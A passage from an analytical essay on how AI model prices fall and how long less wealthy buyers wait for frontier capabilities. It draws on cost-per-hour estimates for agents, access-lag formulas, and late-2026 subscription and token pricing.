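Denain describes several of the technical changes. A company can distil a large model into a smaller one that needs less computation per token. It can also serve the same model more efficiently, for instance by having a small model draft several tokens that the large one checks at once. And it can train a model to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

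Competition can lower prices much faster than better chips or training methods can. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models went from 83 times the price per token of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, and attributes the fall to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China. Chips and training methods don't improve that much in six months, so a large part of the earlier price was probably a premium that OpenAI could charge while it had few rivals. Roodman and Bye suggest the same explanation for the very fast declines just after a model reaches a new score.

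A company can also sell below cost for as long as investors are willing to cover the losses. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. He expected the decline to look much flatter with those losses added in. None of the estimates adjusts for them.

Denain also thinks a model below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities as an agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself), however well a company distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle to him. A small model might match an older, larger one on a benchmark but fail more often on work unlike the test. Its user would then pay for retries and checking, which the measured price leaves out.

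## Who can afford the newest capability, and how long others wait

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Most benchmark questions have short answers, but AI companies increasingly sell agents for jobs that would take a person hours. METR, an organisation that tests such agents, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for about seven years. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of an hour's work had grown too.

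Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon, divided by the task's length. If a two-hour task costs $10 for a model with a two-hour horizon, its rate is $5 an hour. He worked from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with its budget. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR keeps running each model until more computation clearly stops helping, often well past that point. On the chart, extra money at first lengthens the horizon more than proportionately, then returns diminish and the curve flattens. The hourly rate is lowest where diminishing returns set in, which Ord calls the sweet spot.

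At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.40 an hour and o3 costs $40, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Rates climb steeply as a model nears its limit. Grok 4's rate reaches $13 an hour where its performance levels off. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full task horizon of an hour and a half. The $0.40 and $350 rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different models, one doing its cheapest work and the other its hardest.

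Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He had only a few models and did not plot their rates against release dates. He also suspected that METR's cost estimates for the OpenAI models, which were based on o1's prices, were several times too high. Because o3 and GPT-5 have some of the highest rates on the chart, that error could account for much of the trend.

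A reply to Ord came to the opposite conclusion, using METR's records of individual attempts. For successful attempts on tasks close to each model's time horizon, it estimated the model's cost from token counts and divided that by what a person would cost for the same task. Recent models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this ratio had not risen as horizons grew. Capping the spending on each task at a thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed progress, and the horizon still doubled about every three months.

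The two analyses measure the cost of a task differently. Ord used the budget a model may spend on any one task, which has to be large enough for its most expensive successes. GPT-5 needs a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its median cost for succeeding at a task of that length is $1.29. The larger budget raises the measured horizon partly because it lets the model complete much longer tasks, so Ord's method divides the price of roughly a four-hour task by a horizon of under two hours. According to the reply, the resulting figure is 9 to 64 times too high.

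The reply's measure is closer to what a buyer pays. Its main figure leaves out failed attempts, but even with them included, a model that succeeds half the time costs only about 6% as much as a person, if a failure costs as much as a success. Models may also succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make the ratio of model cost to human cost too low. But that bias would have to grow from one model to the next to hide a rising trend.

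If the longest task a model can manage doubles in length every three months and always costs 3% of what a person would be paid to do it, the price of that task rises 16-fold a year. A company that would otherwise hire an engineer still saves money, while a student or small charity that could never have hired one needs 16 times as much each year to keep running the longest tasks. As Epoch AI pointed out, however, all the models Ord compared were state of the art when they came out, so his figures don't show what later buyers pay for the same work.

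### From price declines to waiting times

The rate at which prices fall determines how long those later buyers wait. Suppose a capability costs *P* when it first goes on sale and its cost falls by a factor of *k* each year. After *t* years it costs *P*/*k*^*t*. A buyer who can spend only *P*/*R* can afford it once *k*^*t* equals *R*, so the wait, or access lag, is

*t* = log *R* / log *k*

The table uses the slow end of Epoch AI's estimate from February 2026, its average rate from September 2026 and the fastest rate from March 2025.

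| Buyer's budget, as a share of the launch price | Cost falls 5-fold a year | 13-fold | 900-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.3 years |
| A hundredth | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 0.7 years |
| A thousandth | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.0 years |

Waits grow far more slowly than gaps in wealth. A buyer who can pay a hundredth of the launch price waits only twice as long as one who can pay a tenth. The last column is the least reliable because the 900-fold rate comes from just seven months of data, and prices would have to fall at that rate for a year to reach a thousandth of the launch price.

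Waits differ by task because prices fall faster for some tasks than for others. At the rates Roodman and Bye report, a buyer with a hundredth of the launch price waits 2.0 to 2.4 years for games of skill and 1.6 to 1.7 years for mathematics. The decline also slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If it slows evenly between those rates and then holds steady, buyers with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the launch price, the three budgets in the table, wait about 0.6, 1.4 and 2.7 years. Compared with a constant 13-fold annual fall, this shortens the wait by almost four months for the buyer with a tenth of the price and leaves it about the same for the buyer with a thousandth.

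The formula also assumes that the buyer's budget stays the same, that the company sells to anyone who can pay and that a cheap model with the same score is equally useful. Real prices drop in steps when new models come out. If the price of a completed task is no longer falling, then *k* is 1 and the wait never ends. Zhu reached that conclusion about the price in the September 2026 version of the price index but not in the November one.

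If the price of the newest capability rises each year, buyers who can't afford it wait longer for each new one. Suppose each year's newest capability costs three times as much as the previous year's. A buyer whose fixed budget covers a tenth of the price this year can cover a thirtieth next year and a ninetieth the year after. If the price of each capability then falls 13-fold a year, the buyer waits 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8 years for the three capabilities. The buyer eventually gets every capability, but each wait is about five months longer than the last.

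### When a delay matters

Waiting does little harm when the need is fixed. A clinic that wants its letters translated accurately can start once a good enough model is affordable, and it loses nothing when a better one appears. Many businesses seem to buy AI for work like this. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Frontier models' share of their usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some of these businesses may have been satisfied with cheaper models, but others may have switched because they couldn't afford the best ones, and spending data can't distinguish between these reasons.

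Waiting for prices to fall does more harm when a rival already has the newer model, because the buyer's position then depends on the gap between their models, and a lower price for last year's model doesn't close it. A firm that always gets new models three months before its competitors keeps its advantage even though each model soon becomes cheap. In computer security, an attacker with a newer model can find a flaw that the defender's older model misses, and affordable access a year later won't undo the break-in. An election campaign can't wait for lower prices, because the vote will be over by then.

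### Lags in practice

Open-weight models show how quickly capabilities spread beyond the companies that first sell them. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models that can run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Larger open-weight models are closer. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best of them about three months behind the best closed models, based on general benchmark scores. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where a delay matters more.

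These lags are mostly shorter than the waits in the table, but they measure when people can download a model, not when they can afford to run it. As Ord has argued, users of open weights must supply their own computation. The owner of a graphics card can run a small model all day for little more than the price of electricity, but can't run a thousand copies at once or run a very large model through hours of reasoning. Users of open weights pay for longer reasoning, as a company's customers do.

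Some models need far more computation to run than others. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once using Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. An agent using the stronger model therefore needs about 30 to 60 times as much hardware. Even if Anthropic made no profit, its best model would still be much more expensive to run.

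A company can also shorten the lag by undercutting its own best model. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said matched Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. Its input and output tokens cost 40% as much as Fable 5.1's (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5*). Vonk had written about the launch of Fable 5.1 three weeks earlier, whereas a price cut of that size would take about four months if prices fell 13-fold a year.

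Users save less on agents than those prices suggest. An agent rereads its whole working context at every step, mostly from a stored copy called a cache, and Anthropic says these cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. A million tokens of cache reads cost $0.20 with Opus 5.5 and $0.25 with Fable 5.1, so Opus 5.5 is only 20% cheaper. If cache reads make up more than half of a Fable 5.1 bill, switching to Opus 5.5 saves less than 40% unless the agent also uses fewer tokens.

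### What each price buys in late 2026

Subscriptions divide access differently, because each plan combines certain models with a usage allowance. The table shows OpenAI's plans in the autumn of 2026, shortly before it released GPT-6.2. The free plan's details come from OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and those of the most expensive plans come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. In the table, Work is an agent for longer jobs, and Codex is for software development.

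| ChatGPT plan | Monthly price | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol in chat; GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex |
| Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra, in chat |
| Pro 200 | $200 | The same, with more use |
| Pro 500 | $500 | The largest allowance, and the much faster Ultrafast mode |

OpenAI also sells a plan called Go, which launched at $8 a month with ten times as many messages as the free plan.

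Plus subscribers waited hardly any longer than richer customers for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first gave it to selected organisations and promised it to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users within days. Notebookcheck reported that the rollout reached Plus a day after the 3 September announcement, although using Astra in an ordinary chat required a Pro plan. Free users are further behind. According to Jordan News' *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus*, they never got GPT-5.6 Sol and instead got the lighter Luna about a month after Sol came out.

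In early 2025, Ord considered equal access over because one plan cost ten times as much as the ordinary one. The most expensive plan now costs 25 times as much as Plus, but $20 still buys some use of OpenAI's best public model. The bigger difference is how much a subscriber can use it. Tasks that need long reasoning use up an allowance fastest, so a usage limit works much like a price on inference. OpenAI promises in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, so customers can get more done within their limits.

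Customers who pay by the token have no such allowance and can buy as much as they can afford. The prices below are from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
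| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (scheduled price from 1 December) | $4 | $20 |

Prices of $8 and $40 average $16 per million tokens under the weighting in Epoch AI's March 2025 analysis. That is less than half of GPT-4's $37.50 in March 2023, so the best models have become cheaper per token. If using them to their limit costs more, it is because they use more tokens. Shopping around for a closed model doesn't help much. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists eight providers of Astra, and none charges less than OpenAI.

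Customers can also pay to have the same model work faster. According to TrustList, Astra's Ultrafast mode costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. Buyers who accept a delay of up to eight hours pay 40% less than the standard rate, and those who send work in batches pay half. From March, the most expensive way of using Astra will therefore cost 12 times as much as the cheapest. The extra speed is worth a lot to a programmer waiting for an agent but very little to someone processing an archive overnight.

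*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) appears to show that prices fall more slowly at the top of the market. It estimates that input prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models, 1.55 years for mid-priced models and 3.59 years for flagship models. The flagship estimate rests on 12 prices, and the fitted trend explains only 3% of their variation. Du also defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a top model drops out of the group if its price falls to $5 or less. Opus 5.5, at $4, would count as a mid-priced model even though it does nearly the same work as Fable 5.1.

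The mid-priced group seems to follow a different rule. Its stated upper limit is $5, but Du illustrates its price decline with OpenAI's models from GPT-4 at $30 to GPT-4.1 at $2. The mid-priced trend follows a line of models as it gets cheaper, while the other trend includes only models that are still expensive, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how long buyers wait.

### Access by permission and inside the companies

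Some buyers can't get the newest capability at any price. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, ran on the same underlying model, and each cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but an older model answered on some sensitive topics. Mythos 5 had fewer of these restrictions, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

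By November, Anthropic was accepting applications for Mythos 5.2 from organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. It had cut the price of both models by a fifth, but a lower price doesn't shorten the wait for buyers without permission to use Mythos. Restricting access can still protect people who don't have it, for instance when defenders use the model to fix widely used software before attackers have anything as good. Whether this protection justifies the exclusion depends on the risk of misuse and on how fairly Anthropic chooses among applicants.

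The companies' own staff can use models without a subscription or permission to buy, including models that are not on sale. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 21 working days, that is about $50,000, or 100 times the price of the $500 plan. The comparison overstates the gap if the plan includes more use than $500 would buy at list prices. OpenAI also pays only the cost of running the models, which list prices don't show.

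With costs falling 13-fold a year, a customer with a hundredth of that researcher's budget would wait 1.8 years to buy the same amount of work at the same level. Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers use much of their AI to develop the company's next models.
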